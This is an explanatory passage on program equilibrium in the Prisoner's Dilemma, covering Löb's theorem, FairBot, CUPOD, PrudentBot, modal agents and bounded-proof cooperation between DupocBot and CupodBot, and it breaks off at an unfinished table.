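Löb's theorem applies to mutual cooperation between two FairBots because PA can prove that a proof of their cooperation would make them cooperate. The same argument fails for mutual defection because nothing in FairBot's code responds to a proof of defection. Barasz and colleagues say that "the positive criterion for action" breaks the symmetry. Defection can look self-fulfilling, since both FairBots would defect if there were no proof that they cooperate, but Löb's theorem requires more than an outcome that would be consistent if it happened.

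In the full version of Slepnev's one-program puzzle, the program first looks for a proof that it returns 1, and returns 1 if it finds one. If that search fails, it does the same for 2, then for 3, and returns 0 if all three searches fail. Only the first of these predictions meets the condition, although all three look self-fulfilling. A proof that the program returns 1 makes it return 1, whatever else is provable. A proof that it returns 2 makes it return 2 only if the search for 1 has failed, and that search succeeds. So the program returns 1, but it would return 2 if the programmer swapped the first two searches.

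### Waiting for a proof of defection

Suppose a programmer wants something friendlier than FairBot and writes a program that gives its opponent the benefit of the doubt. Critch and colleagues call it CUPOD, for "cooperate unless proof of defection":

```
CUPOD(opponent):
    if there is a proof that "opponent(CUPOD) == D": return D
    else: return C
```

This version of CUPOD, like DupocBot, looks only for proofs of at most k symbols. Two CUPODs both defect, although one might expect from the regress argument that they would never find a proof of defection and so would cooperate. Let P be the statement "CUPOD(CUPOD) = D". If P has a proof, CUPOD defects, so PA proves □P → P. By Löb's theorem, PA then proves P, so each program finds the proof and defects. With the length limit, the result holds for large k.

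| | FairBot | CUPOD |
|---|---|---|
| **What it looks for** | a proof that the opponent cooperates | a proof that the opponent defects |
| **Move if it finds no proof** | D | C |
| **What soundness rules out** | it cooperates while the opponent defects | it defects while the opponent cooperates |
| **Payoff against its own copy** | 2 | 0 |

CUPOD is friendly in the sense that it never exploits another program. But when either program plays against a copy of itself, it does the opposite of its default move. Each program uses its default only when there is no proof, and Löb's theorem guarantees that there is one when the two players are copies.

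### Do suspicious people cooperate?

Some people find this result too strange to be useful. *Seek mistakes in the space between math and reality*, an essay about valid theorems that people apply where the assumptions fail, calls FairBot "Suspicious-FairBot" and an unlimited CUPOD "Naive-FairBot". Its author finds it very strange that the suspicious program should cooperate with itself while the naive one defects. In the comments, the author imagines Alice, who says she will cooperate if she knows you will and otherwise defect, and Bob, who says he will defect if he knows you will and otherwise cooperate. The author would rather play against Bob, and thinks two Bobs are much more likely to cooperate than two Alices. On this view, the mathematics is correct but doesn't tell us what such people will do.

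The essay also mentions a "Neutral-FairBot", which cooperates if it finds a proof of cooperation and defects if it finds a proof of defection, so it apparently has to do both against itself. The author later suggested that the order of the two searches determines which it does, as in Slepnev's puzzle. The program cooperates with its copy if it looks for a proof of cooperation first, and defects if it looks for a proof of defection first.

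With no limit on proof length, Naive-FairBot cooperates with FairBot, and FairBot defects. One commenter was therefore wrong to object that Naive-FairBot isn't really the more cooperative program because it defects against FairBot. To defect, Naive-FairBot would need a proof that FairBot defects, which means a proof that FairBot's search fails. That would prove PA consistent, so there isn't one. To cooperate, FairBot would need a proof that Naive-FairBot's search fails, which is impossible for the same reason. FairBot's player gets 3 and the other gets −1. Critch and colleagues conjecture that the result is the same for programs with a length limit.

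So the mathematics partly supports the essay. Someone who plays like FairBot earns 3 against Bob and only 2 against Alice. They differ on what happens when two Bobs or two Alices meet, and that outcome depends on how well the players understand each other. If the limit on proof length is very low, DupocBot and CUPOD make their default moves. Two CUPODs then cooperate and two DupocBots defect, as the essay's author expects of Bobs and Alices. People who have only heard each other's promises are probably closer to this case than to the one with long proofs.

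In *Löbian emotional processing of emergent cooperation*, Critch says that Löb's theorem "probably sometimes" describes how people naturally cooperate, even people who know no logic. But he stresses that this pattern of reasoning isn't a theorem for people, because its conclusion can fail even when its conditions hold. For example, someone who could work out that a friend will cooperate might not actually work it out.

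Critch and colleagues draw a lesson for institutions from the difference between short and long proofs. Two organizations with policies like CUPOD's may cooperate only because neither understands the other well enough to predict a defection. If they then become more transparent to each other, they may start to defect. Critch and colleagues therefore suggest that an institution consider changing its policy from "cooperate unless we know they won't" to "cooperate once we know they will" before it reveals its inner workings.

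## How are the outcomes between proof-searching programs calculated?

We can use Löb's theorem to work out what two FairBots do, but finding a new proof for every other pair of programs would be tedious. Barasz and colleagues found a large class of programs for which this is unnecessary. A short formula describes each program in the class, and a calculation that fits in a small table gives the moves of any two.

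### Writing a program as a formula

FairBot cooperates with an opponent X exactly when PA proves that X cooperates with it:

FairBot(X) = C ↔ □[X(FairBot) = C].

The symbol ↔ means "exactly when". CooperateBot's formula is ⊤, which stands for any statement that is always true, and DefectBot's is ⊥, which stands for a contradiction such as 0 = 1. So □⊥ means that PA proves a contradiction, that is, PA is inconsistent.

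A modal agent is a program for which PA can prove an equivalence of this kind. The formula may use "and", "or", "not", "if … then" and □ to combine statements about the opponent's move against the program itself or against simpler modal agents. FairBot has rank 0 because its formula mentions no other program. A program of rank 1 may also mention programs of rank 0, and so on, so the chain of references always ends.

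Every statement about the opponent's move must also be inside a box. A modal agent can respond to what PA proves about its opponent, but not to the opponent's move itself. Without this restriction, programs could have rules like "copy the opponent" or "do the opposite", and several pairs of moves, or none, may satisfy two such rules at once. According to Barasz and colleagues, this problem often arises in an earlier approach by van der Hoek, Witteveen and Wooldridge, in which strategies respond directly to each other's outputs.

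### Provability logic

Provability logic studies how □ behaves and ignores everything else about arithmetic. The standard version is called GL, after Gödel and Löb. It consists of ordinary logic, two axioms and a rule:

- **Axiom 1:** □(P → Q) → (□P → □Q)
- **Axiom 2:** □(□P → P) → □P
- **Rule:** if GL proves P, it also proves □P

The first axiom is the second derivability condition from the proof of Löb's theorem, and the second axiom is Löb's theorem written as a single statement.

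If GL proves a formula, then PA proves every sentence we get by replacing the formula's letters with sentences of arithmetic. Robert Solovay proved the converse, that if PA proves all of those sentences, GL proves the formula. *Mechanizing Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems and Provability Logic* (2026) calls this the most important result in the field and verifies it in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. So GL contains every general law about □ that PA can prove. Arbital's *Modal combat* points out that a computer can always decide whether GL proves a given formula, which is a major advantage over PA. The tradeoff is that GL can't express "for all" or "there exists".

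Modal agents rely on GL's fixed-point theorem. Suppose a statement p is equivalent to a formula that mentions p only inside boxes. By the theorem, p is then equivalent to a formula that doesn't mention p at all, and any two solutions for p are provably equivalent.

| Equation | Solution | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| **p ↔ □p** (Henkin's sentence) | ⊤ | p is provable and true |
| **p ↔ ¬□p** (Gödel's sentence) | ¬□⊥ | p is equivalent to "PA is consistent" |

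Two modal agents give two equations, one for each agent's move. Substituting one equation into the other leaves a single equation in which the remaining move appears only inside boxes, so the theorem applies. Each pair of modal agents therefore has exactly one outcome, which depends only on their formulas. Rewriting a program in another language doesn't change the outcome as long as PA can prove that the formula still describes the program.

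### Calculating the moves level by level

We could find the solution by algebra, but it is easier to use a table. Logicians call the method Kripke semantics, after Saul Kripke. *Payorian cooperation is easy with Kripke frames* compares it to using a truth table in ordinary logic, where we check cases instead of writing a proof. For modal agents, the cases are a series of levels:

1. At level 0, count every statement of the form □P as true.
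2. Use the two formulas to work out both moves at that level.
3. Go up one level. Count □P as true if P was true at every lower level, and as false otherwise.
4. Work out both moves again.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until two levels in a row agree on every boxed statement. The moves at that point are the outcome.

If a formula mentions a third program, we also need the opponent's moves against that program at each level.

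The moves at any level depend only on boxed statements, which depend only on lower levels, so the calculation is never circular. It also has to end. Once P is false at some level, □P is false at every higher level, so a boxed statement can change only once, as *Modal combat for games other than the prisoner's dilemma* observes. If the formulas contain five boxed statements, there can be at most five changes, so two neighbouring levels must agree by level 6. After that, nothing changes, because each new level repeats the same calculation.

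Two FairBots settle immediately:

| Level | □(second cooperates) | □(first cooperates) | First FairBot | Second FairBot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **0** | true | true | C | C |
| **1** | true | true | C | C |

At level 0 both boxes are true by definition, so both programs cooperate. That makes both boxes true at level 1, so both programs cooperate there too, and the same step applies at every higher level. Löb's theorem holds on the levels for the same reason. If □P → P holds at every level, then P is true at level 0, because □P is true there. That makes □P true at level 1, so P is true there too, and so on for every higher level.

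FairBot needs one more step against DefectBot:

| Level | □(DefectBot cooperates) | FairBot | DefectBot |
|---|---|---|---|
| **0** | true | C | D |
| **1** | false | D | D |
| **2** | false | D | D |

FairBot cooperates with DefectBot at level 0 because level 0 describes a situation in which PA is inconsistent and so proves everything, including that DefectBot cooperates.

### What the levels mean

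PA+1 is the system PA with the added axiom ¬□⊥, which states that PA is consistent. PA+2 is PA+1 with an added axiom stating that PA+1 is consistent, and so on. At level 1, PA is consistent but PA+1 is not. At level 2, PA+1 is also consistent but PA+2 is not, and each further level adds one more consistent system.

All of these systems are consistent, so no single level describes the real situation. The real outcome is the one that persists as the levels go up. Barasz and colleagues define it this way, evaluating the formulas on the assumption that PA is consistent, that PA+1 is consistent, and so on.

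The level from which a result always holds also determines how strong a system we need to prove it. If a result holds at level n and every level above it, PA+n proves it. Two FairBots cooperate from level 0, so PA proves this. FairBot defects against DefectBot only from level 1, so PA can't prove this, but PA+1 can.

Some pairs take longer. Consider a program that cooperates unless PA proves that its opponent cooperates with it. Call it OppositeBot:

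OppositeBot(X) = C ↔ ¬□[X(OppositeBot) = C].

| Level | □(OppositeBot cooperates) | □(FairBot cooperates) | FairBot | OppositeBot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **0** | true | true | C | D |
| **1** | false | true | D | D |
| **2** | false | false | D | C |
| **3** | false | false | D | C |

At level 1, FairBot defects because OppositeBot defected at level 0. OppositeBot still defects at level 1, because FairBot cooperated at level 0, the only lower level. It switches to cooperation at level 2, after FairBot's defection at level 1. FairBot's player ends up with 3 and OppositeBot's with −1. FairBot defects even though OppositeBot cooperates, because only PA+2 and stronger systems prove that OppositeBot cooperates, and FairBot accepts only proofs in PA.

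Arbital uses this pair as an example and finds a correct formula for OppositeBot's move, which simplifies to ¬□□⊥. This means that PA+1 is consistent, which is true, so OppositeBot cooperates, as in the table. Arbital mistakenly calls the formula false.

### PrudentBot

Barasz and colleagues think that FairBot's cooperation with CooperateBot is a real fault, and they warn against feeling sorry for CooperateBot. Suppose you have a cold and are deciding whether to go out and infect your friends. The cold virus also has a "choice", since it could mutate and put you in hospital, where it would have a small chance of causing a larger outbreak. With suitable payoffs, this is a Prisoner's Dilemma in which the virus is CooperateBot. Nobody would feel obliged to spread the virus in return for its not mutating.

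Their solution is PrudentBot:

```
PrudentBot(opponent):
    if PA proves "opponent(PrudentBot) == C"
       and PA+1 proves "opponent(DefectBot) == D": return C
    else: return D
```

The first check is the same as FairBot's and makes PrudentBot unexploitable for the same reason. The second confirms that the opponent doesn't cooperate with every program.

To write PrudentBot as a formula, we need to express "PA+1 proves Q" using PA's box. PA+1 has only one axiom that PA lacks, so it proves Q exactly when PA proves "if PA is consistent, then Q". The formula is therefore

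PrudentBot(X) = C ↔ □[X(PrudentBot) = C] and □(¬□⊥ → [X(DefectBot) = D]).

DefectBot passes PrudentBot's second check, since it defects against everyone, but it fails the first check from level 1 on. So PrudentBot cooperates with DefectBot at level 0 and defects at every higher level, just as FairBot does.

CooperateBot always passes the first check, so only the second one matters:

| Level | □⊥ | Second check | PrudentBot | CooperateBot |
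|---|---|---|---|---|
| **0** | true | true | C | C |
| **1** | false | true | C | C |
| **2** | false | false | D | C |
| **3** | false | false | D | C |

The second check passes at a given level when the statement "if PA is consistent, then CooperateBot defects against DefectBot" is true at every lower level. The statement is true at level 0, but only because PA is inconsistent there. At level 1, PA is consistent and CooperateBot still cooperates with DefectBot, so the statement is false and the check fails from level 2 on.

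This table also shows why we have to compare the boxed statements and not just the moves. Both programs cooperate at levels 0 and 1, but □⊥ changes between those levels, which changes PrudentBot's move at level 2. Stopping as soon as the moves repeated would lead to the wrong conclusion that PrudentBot cooperates with CooperateBot.

FairBot cooperates with DefectBot only at level 0, where PA is inconsistent, so "if PA is consistent, then FairBot defects against DefectBot" is true at every level. FairBot therefore passes PrudentBot's second check at every level, and only the first check affects the outcome. PrudentBot then acts like another FairBot, and the two cooperate. PrudentBot also cooperates with DefectBot only at level 0, so it passes its own second check, and two PrudentBots cooperate.

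| Opponent | PrudentBot's move | Opponent's move | PrudentBot's payoff | FairBot's payoff against the same opponent | Weakest system that proves PrudentBot's move |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **PrudentBot** | C | C | 2 | 2 | PA |
| **FairBot** | C | C | 2 | 2 | PA |
| **CooperateBot** | D | C | 3 | 2 | PA+2 |
| **DefectBot** | D | D | 0 | 0 | PA+1 |

No program can earn more than 2 against an unexploitable one, so two PrudentBots form a program equilibrium, as do a PrudentBot and a FairBot.

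### Why the second check needs PA+1

Suppose a programmer simplifies PrudentBot by running both checks in PA. The second check then asks whether the opponent defected against DefectBot at every lower level, including level 0. FairBot and both versions of PrudentBot make the same moves against DefectBot, so one table covers all three as opponents:

| Level | Opponent's move against DefectBot | Second check in PA | Second check in PA+1 |
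|---|---|---|---|
| **0** | C | true | true |
| **1** | D | false | true |
| **2** | D | false | true |

The check in PA fails because of level 0. PA is inconsistent at that level, so the extra axiom in PA+1 rules that level out.

To prove that FairBot defects against DefectBot, PA would have to prove its own consistency, which it can't do, so the simplified program never finds the second proof it needs. It defects against FairBot from level 1, FairBot defects against it from level 2, and both get 0. The simplified program also defects against a copy of itself.

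An opponent may need more than one extra axiom. Take the earlier program that cooperates if PA proves that PA proves that its opponent cooperates, and call it DoubleFairBot. It cooperates with FairBot, but a commenter on *Is there only one FairBot?* noticed that PrudentBot defects against it. The levels show what happens:

| Level | DoubleFairBot against DefectBot | PrudentBot's second check | PrudentBot | DoubleFairBot against PrudentBot |
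|---|---|---|---|---|
| **0** | C | true | C | C |
| **1** | C | true | C | C |
| **2** | D | false | D | C |
| **3** | D | false | D | C |
| **4** | D | false | D | D |

DoubleFairBot's two boxes delay its response by two levels instead of one. It still cooperates with DefectBot at level 1, where PA is consistent, so from level 2 on it fails PrudentBot's second check and PrudentBot defects. DoubleFairBot keeps cooperating at levels 2 and 3, where PrudentBot seems to be exploiting it, but from level 4 on both defect.

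Arbital's claim that PrudentBot dominates FairBot holds for the four opponents in the results table but not in general, since FairBot earns 2 against DoubleFairBot and PrudentBot earns 0.

Running PrudentBot's second check in PA+2 fixes this case because it rules out levels 0 and 1. The new version cooperates with DoubleFairBot and still defects against CooperateBot, though only from level 3 up. Barasz and colleagues note that using a much stronger system for the second check lets PrudentBot cooperate with more programs without making it less safe.

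### Could PrudentBot do without DefectBot?

The reference to DefectBot looks arbitrary, since DefectBot is only a stand-in for a PrudentBot that defects.

Barasz and colleagues prove that a modal agent must refer to some third program if it is to cooperate mutually with FairBot and defect against CooperateBot. Suppose that FairBot and a rank-0 program, which refers to no third program, cooperate with each other. FairBot cooperates only if PA proves that the program does, and if PA proves that, it also proves that FairBot cooperates in return. PA also proves that CooperateBot cooperates. A rank-0 program's formula mentions only the opponent's move against the program itself, so the program can't distinguish FairBot from CooperateBot and must cooperate with both.

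Letting a program's formula mention its own move as well doesn't help. Barasz and colleagues show that if this move is inside a box too, we can always rewrite the formula without it. For example, a program based on a lemma by James Payor cooperates if PA proves "if PA proves that I cooperate, my opponent cooperates". *Is there only one FairBot?* points out that this rule is equivalent to FairBot's. Both programs cooperate at a given level if the opponent cooperates at every lower level, and otherwise defect.

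*Payorian cooperation is easy with Kripke frames* favors Payor's version because the proof that two copies cooperate is easier to follow. It describes the levels as me, you as I imagine you, and me as I imagine you imagining me. The proof goes only two levels deep, while the paper's proof for the usual FairBot goes four.

In the comments, the same author tried to build a PrudentBot that doesn't use DefectBot. The proposed program cooperates if PA proves two things about its opponent:

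1. If PA proves that I cooperate, my opponent cooperates.
2. If PA proves that I defect, my opponent defects.

This program fails against every opponent, including FairBot, even though its conditions seem to be exactly what a prudent program should check. At level 0, PA proves both that the program cooperates and that it defects, so the two conditions require the opponent to both cooperate and defect. No opponent can do this, so the program defects at every level from 1 up. PrudentBot avoids the problem because its second condition applies only if PA is consistent.

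### What the calculation leaves out

The method works only if both programs are modal agents, and many programs aren't. CliqueBot isn't one, because it cooperates with its own copy but defects against a program that behaves identically but has different source code. That distinction can't be expressed as a formula about the opponent's moves, and Barasz and colleagues prove that modal agents always treat two programs alike if PA can prove that they behave alike. The framework also doesn't cover a program that cooperates only with opponents it can prove unexploitable, because being unexploitable is a claim about every possible opponent, and GL can't quantify over opponents. Barasz and colleagues leave such programs as an open problem.

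Grounded FairBot isn't a modal agent either, because modal agents can't toss coins. This restriction matters little in the Prisoner's Dilemma but a lot in Matching Pennies. *Modal combat for games other than the prisoner's dilemma* extends the framework to any game by giving a program one formula for each possible move. It proves that for any finite list of modal agents in Matching Pennies, some other modal agent beats them all. At each level, the winning program plays the move that would have beaten its opponent one level lower, and it stops adjusting at some high level. Every program on the list eventually settles on one move, and by then the winning program is playing the move that beats it.

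Matching Pennies therefore has no equilibrium between modal agents, even if the players choose their programs at random. Any random choice puts nearly all of its probability on some finite list of programs, and the other player can submit a program that beats every program on that list. The ordinary game has an equilibrium in which both players toss a fair coin. The same essay shows that allowing the programs themselves to randomize restores an equilibrium.

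Calculating the outcome is different from running the programs. FairBot and PrudentBot search for proofs of any length (noted for FairBot in *Math for AI safety*, 2026), so an ordinary computer running either of them against DefectBot would search forever. LaVictoire and colleagues therefore describe their programs as consulting an oracle, an imaginary device that determines whether a given statement has a proof.

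We can still calculate what programs with such an oracle would do, because the levels replace the endless search with a finite table. LaVictoire and colleagues wrote a Haskell program that does this for any two modal agents. An ordinary computer could therefore play the game if the players submitted formulas instead of source code. A. M. Berns has since formalised modal agents in a 2026 Lean library, which also has no limit on proof length. Duclaux and colleagues describe that library as the closest earlier work to their own.

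Real programs have to stop searching eventually. Barasz and colleagues say that there are also versions of their programs with a limit on proof length, and that all their theorems hold for these versions with the right parameters. They leave the details to the reader.

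## Do the results hold when proofs must be short?

The simplest results still hold when proofs must be short. Two copies of DupocBot(k), the version of FairBot that ignores proofs of more than k symbols, cooperate if k is large enough. Results that require one program to prove that another program's proof search fails are harder to carry over. Some of these cases are still undecided, including whether a length-limited PrudentBot cooperates with its own copy.

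A limit on proof length keeps a real program from searching forever for a proof that doesn't exist, but even a finite search can be too slow to be practical. With an alphabet of 100 characters, there are 10²⁰ texts of ten characters. Critch and colleagues point out that their theorems don't depend on the order in which a program tries the texts. If two DupocBots happened to try the right proof first, both would cooperate within a fraction of a second. Critch and colleagues conjecture that DupocBots using the search techniques of existing proof software could cooperate on an ordinary home computer, but they leave building them as an open problem.

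### Why a limit seems to break the argument

The proof of Löb's theorem relies on the fact that if a sentence has a proof, there is also a proof that it has one. The length of this second proof matters only when proof length is limited. The obvious way to prove that a text of k symbols is a valid proof is to quote it and check every line, which takes more than k symbols. A program that only searches proofs of up to k symbols won't find that second proof.

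Joining two proofs adds their lengths. So if we limit every "has a proof" in Löb's argument to proofs of length at most k, the resulting proof of cooperation is longer than k, and DupocBot(k) never checks it. Raising the limit doesn't help, because the programs then need proofs about each other's longer searches.

Critch (2016) found a way around this in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, and the *Journal of Symbolic Logic* published the result in 2019. The argument uses a self-referential sentence about proofs much shorter than k, so that everything it builds from those proofs is still shorter than k.

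### Löb's theorem with a limit

The theorem makes four assumptions about the proof system:

- It can express every computable function.
- It can write the number k with about log k symbols, as binary notation does.
- It allows abbreviations, so a proof doesn't have to repeat a long expression.
- It can check its own proofs cheaply. If a proof has n symbols, the system can prove that it is valid in at most c × n symbols, for some constant c.

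Critch and colleagues use the last assumption. Critch's original theorem allows checking to take any computable amount of work, but more work requires a higher limit on the search.

Let P(k) be a statement about the number k. For a search with limit k, the theorem is:

**Suppose the system proves that, for every k, if P(k) has a proof of at most k symbols, then P(k). Then there is a threshold such that the system proves P(k) for all k above it.**

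To sketch the proof, call a proof short if it has at most √k symbols.

1. By the diagonal lemma, there is a sentence S(k) that is equivalent to "if S(k) has a short proof, then P(k)".
2. Suppose S(k) has a short proof.
3. The system can check that proof, so it can prove "S(k) has a short proof" in at most c√k symbols.
4. Joining the proofs from steps 2 and 3 gives a proof of P(k). It has about (1 + c)√k symbols, plus some multiple of log k for writing out k. If k is large, the total is less than k.
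5. So P(k) has a proof of at most k symbols, and by the premise P(k) is true.
6. Steps 2 to 5 show that, for all large k, if S(k) has a short proof, then P(k). By step 1, this is S(k) itself.
7. So far we have a single proof in which k is a variable. Its length, N, is the same however large k is. To prove S(k) for a particular k, we only have to fill in the number, which takes about 2N + log k symbols in total. For large k this is less than √k, so S(k) has a short proof.
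8. By step 6, P(k) follows.

Suppose, for example, that k is 10¹², that checking a proof multiplies its length by 100, and that N is 100,000. These numbers are made up, but they show how much room there is:

| | Symbols needed | Symbols allowed |
|---|---|---|
| **Proof of P(k) in step 4** | about 10⁸ | 10¹² |
| **Proof of S(k) in step 7** | about 200,000 | 10⁶ |

If k were only 10¹⁰, a short proof could have at most 100,000 symbols, and step 7 would fail.

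Step 7 also shows why the system needs compact notation for numbers. In binary, 10¹² has 40 digits. The traditional notation of Peano Arithmetic represents a number by repeating a "next number" symbol, so writing k alone would take more than k symbols.

### Two DupocBots

Let P(k) be the statement that DupocBot(k) cooperates with its copy. DupocBot(k) cooperates whenever it finds a proof of at most k symbols that its opponent cooperates, so if P(k) has such a proof, P(k) is true. This implication follows from the program's code, and the system can prove it for every k at once, as the theorem requires. Therefore two copies of DupocBot(k) cooperate for every k above some threshold.

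They are also a program equilibrium. DupocBot(k) is unexploitable for the same reason as FairBot, so no other program can earn more than 2 against it.

Critch extends the result to programs with different code and different limits on proof length. Each program's limit must include an allowance for the length of its opponent's code, because statements about an opponent can get longer as its code does. If the work of checking a proof grows linearly with the proof's length, an allowance slightly above six times the square of the opponent's code length is enough. For an opponent whose code has 1,000 characters, that is about six million symbols.

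A limit on proof length makes cooperation depend on how easy the opponent is to understand. If an opponent's code is so tangled that every proof of its cooperation exceeds the limit, DupocBot(k) defects, even though the opponent would cooperate. Critch and colleagues see this as an advantage because it gives programmers a reason to write code whose cooperation is easy to verify.

The theorem doesn't require certainty about the opponent's move. Critch and colleagues describe a version of DupocBot that looks for a proof, of length at most k, that its opponent cooperates with probability at least q. If it finds one, it cooperates with probability q, and otherwise it defects. If q is 0.9 and k is large, two copies both cooperate at least 80% of the time, or 81% if their random choices are independent.

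### How large does k have to be?

Nobody has calculated the threshold. Critch proves only that it exists, and Critch and colleagues list calculating the required proof lengths as an open problem. Duclaux and colleagues don't calculate it either, but for one specific proof system, they prove that the work needed to check a proof of n symbols is at most a polynomial in n of degree 16, instead of assuming that it is linear.

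This is enough for the theorem, but the definition of a short proof has to change, since checking a proof of √k symbols might now take k⁸ symbols. If short proofs instead have at most (log k)² symbols, checking them takes about (log k)³² symbols. With logarithms to base 2 and ignoring constants, this is less than k once k is above 2²⁵⁶, or about 10⁷⁷. The true threshold may be far lower, because the polynomial is only an upper bound on the number of symbols needed.

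### DupocBot against CupodBot

CupodBot(k) is CUPOD, the program that cooperates unless it finds a proof of defection, with its limit set to k. Two copies of CupodBot(k) defect against each other when k is large. The theorem applies to them because their defection is self-fulfilling, like the cooperation of two DupocBots.

When DupocBot(k) meets CupodBot(k), neither prediction is self-fulfilling in this way, so the theorem doesn't help. Without length limits, FairBot defects and CUPOD cooperates, because a proof that either search fails would prove Peano Arithmetic consistent. But Peano Arithmetic can prove that a particular limited search fails, if necessary by checking every text up to the length limit. The outcome therefore depends on whether such a proof fits in k symbols.

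Soundness rules out DupocBot cooperating while CupodBot defects. Three outcomes are left:

| DupocBot(k) | CupodBot(k) | What this outcome requires |
|---|---|---|
| **C** | **C** | DupocBot proves within k symbols that CupodBot's search fails |
| **D** | **D** | CupodBot proves within k symbols that DupocBot's search fails |
| **D** | **C** | Both searches fail |

Critch and colleagues conjectured the outcome in the last row in 2022 but couldn't prove it. They noticed that swapping C and D in the code of either program produces the other. If everything else were symmetric, the two programs would have to make opposite moves, which would leave only that outcome. But swapping the letters in the programs doesn't swap them inside the proof checker. If the system encodes C as 1 and D as 0, for example, a proof that one program cooperates might be shorter than the corresponding proof that another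 defects, and a difference of one symbol could decide whether a search succeeds.

### Swapping C and D

In November 2026, Duclaux and colleagues solved the problem with a proof system that treats the two moves alike. They added two names to Peano Arithmetic, one for C and one for D, and an axiom that one name stands for 0 and the other for 1, without specifying which. The system contains this axiom in both orders, so exchanging the names turns one version into the other.

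Take any proof in this system and swap the two names throughout. The result is also a proof:

- A logical step is still valid, because the rules of logic don't depend on which name appears.
- The axioms of Peano Arithmetic mention neither name, so they don't change.
- The new axiom turns into its other version, which is also an axiom.

Swapping doesn't change a proof's length, because every symbol counts as one. So a statement has a proof of at most k symbols exactly when the swapped statement does.

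The difficulty is in how statements refer to programs. A statement about DupocBot would normally contain DupocBot's code number. Swapping the names C and D leaves that number unchanged, because it contains neither name, so "DupocBot plays C" would become "DupocBot plays D" instead of "CupodBot plays D", which the argument requires.

Duclaux and colleagues solve this by using the smaller of the two programs' code numbers for both. A reference to either program consists of this number and the two names in a particular order. The order determines where each move goes in the code, so one order gives DupocBot and the other gives CupodBot. Swapping the names in a statement therefore also swaps the programs.

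The rest of the argument is short:

1. Suppose that when DupocBot(k) and CupodBot(k) meet, DupocBot plays a and CupodBot plays b.
2. Swap C and D in both programs. DupocBot becomes CupodBot, and CupodBot becomes DupocBot.
3. Each swapped program searches for the swapped version of the original statement, with the same limit. Its search succeeds exactly when the original search did, so it plays the opposite of the original move.
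4. The program that used to be DupocBot is now CupodBot, and it plays the opposite of a.
5. But this is still a match between DupocBot(k) and CupodBot(k), in which CupodBot plays b. So b is the opposite of a.
6. DupocBot never cooperates with a defector. Therefore DupocBot defects and CupodBot cooperates.

DupocBot's player gets 3 and CupodBot's gets −1. This result holds for every k, whereas those from Löb's theorem hold only when k is above a threshold. It also means that DupocBot(k) never finds a proof that CupodBot(k) cooperates, however large k is. Such a proof exists, but it always has more than k symbols.

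The theorem requires a proof system in which swapping C and D turns any proof into another proof. Critch and colleagues had asked about any system that meets their general assumptions, including ones where this may fail, such as a system that sets C to 1 and D to 0. The two programs also need the same limit on proof length, since otherwise swapping C and D doesn't turn one program into the other.

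### When a failed search is hard to prove

Symmetry settled that match because the two programs are mirror images. Most pairs aren't, and then the outcome can depend on how long it takes to prove that a search fails. We might hope that whenever a search of up to k symbols fails, there is a proof of this that also fits within k. The following program, which Duclaux and colleagues use as a counterexample, shows that there isn't always one:

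```
AntiBot(opponent):
    if there is a proof of at most k symbols that "AntiBot(AntiBot) == D": return C
    else: return D
```

If AntiBot found a proof of at most k symbols that its copy defects, it would cooperate, and so would the copy. The proved statement would then be false, which is impossible in a sound system. So the search fails and AntiBot defects. The statement "AntiBot defects against its copy" is therefore true but has no proof of at most k symbols. A proof that the search fails needs only a few more lines to become a proof that AntiBot defects, so it must also be longer than k symbols, or at most a few lines shorter than that.

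A program can be hard to predict without being as contrary as AntiBot. Duclaux and colleagues describe CupodTrollBot, which defects if it finds a proof of at most k symbols that its opponent's code is identical to CupodBot's, and otherwise cooperates. DupocBot's code is different, so if the proof system is sound, CupodTrollBot's search fails and it cooperates with DupocBot. DupocBot can't rely on this argument, because its proofs can't assume that the proof system is sound. It needs a proof of at most k symbols that CupodTrollBot's search through all proofs of up to k symbols fails, and nobody knows whether such a proof exists. If it does, both programs cooperate and each player gets 2. If it doesn't, DupocBot defects, and its player gets 3 while the other gets −1.

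### Short proofs of consistency

This question is closely related to an older one in logic. Let Con(n) be the statement that no proof in Peano Arithmetic of at most n symbols ends in a contradiction. Peano Arithmetic can't prove that it is consistent, but it can prove Con(n) for each particular n. The older question is how long the proof of Con(n) has to be.

*Incompleteness in the finite domain* (Pudlák, 2016) reviews how many symbols a theory needs to prove that none of its own proofs of up to n symbols ends in a contradiction. In 1979, Harvey Friedman proved that it needs at least n^ε, for some ε above 0. Pudlák later showed that some polynomial in n is enough for Peano Arithmetic and many other theories. A proof of n symbols can contain only formulas of limited complexity, and Peano Arithmetic can define truth for those, although it can't define truth for all formulas at once. It can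 then show that every line of such a proof is true, so the last line can't be a contradiction. This avoids checking every possible text of up to n symbols.

Friedman's bound implies Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, as *On Formally Undecidable Propositions of Nondeterministic Complexity and Related Classes* (2026) also explains. If a system proved its own consistency outright, it could prove Con(n) by filling in the number n, which takes only about log n symbols. When n is large, that is fewer than the n^ε symbols the bound requires, so the system cannot prove its own consistency.

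The undecided matches depend on whether Con(n) has a proof of about n symbols. Duclaux and colleagues show that if DupocBot(k) finds a proof that CupodTrollBot cooperates, then Con(n) has a proof in their system that is only slightly longer than k symbols, for an n slightly below k. The known bounds allow a proof that short but don't guarantee one.

AntiBot seems to rule it out, but its search complicates the argument. To show from consistency that the search fails, we suppose that it succeeds and derive a contradiction. The derivation includes both the proof that AntiBot found and a check of that proof. If checking a proof of k symbols takes k¹⁶ symbols, we need Con(n) for an n of about k¹⁶. So this argument shows only that proving Con(n) takes at least about n^(1/16) symbols, which is far less than n.

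The lower bound improves when checking a proof takes less computation. For one convenient proof system, Pudlák reports a lower bound proportional to n/(log n)², and an upper bound proportional to n for theories with finitely many axioms. If n is a million, n/(log n)² is about 2,500, before multiplying by an unknown constant. Even these bounds are too far apart to show whether a million symbols are enough. The answer may also differ between proof systems, since it could depend on a constant factor.

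### PrudentBot with a limit

Critch and colleagues also asked whether there is a version of PrudentBot with a limit on proof length. Duclaux and colleagues define one that cooperates if it proves, in at most k symbols each, that its opponent cooperates with it and that its opponent defects against DefectBot. This program is easy to write, but it is harder to determine whether it still cooperates with DupocBot and itself, as the unlimited PrudentBot does with FairBot and itself.

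Suppose its opponent is DupocBot(k). DupocBot defects against DefectBot because its search for a proof that DefectBot cooperates fails. To pass DupocBot on the second check, PrudentBot has to prove within k symbols that this search fails, which is essentially the problem of proving Con(k) within k symbols. The outcomes for large k are as follows, with PrudentBot's move first:

| Opponent | If the required proof is too long | If it fits within k |
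|---|---|---|
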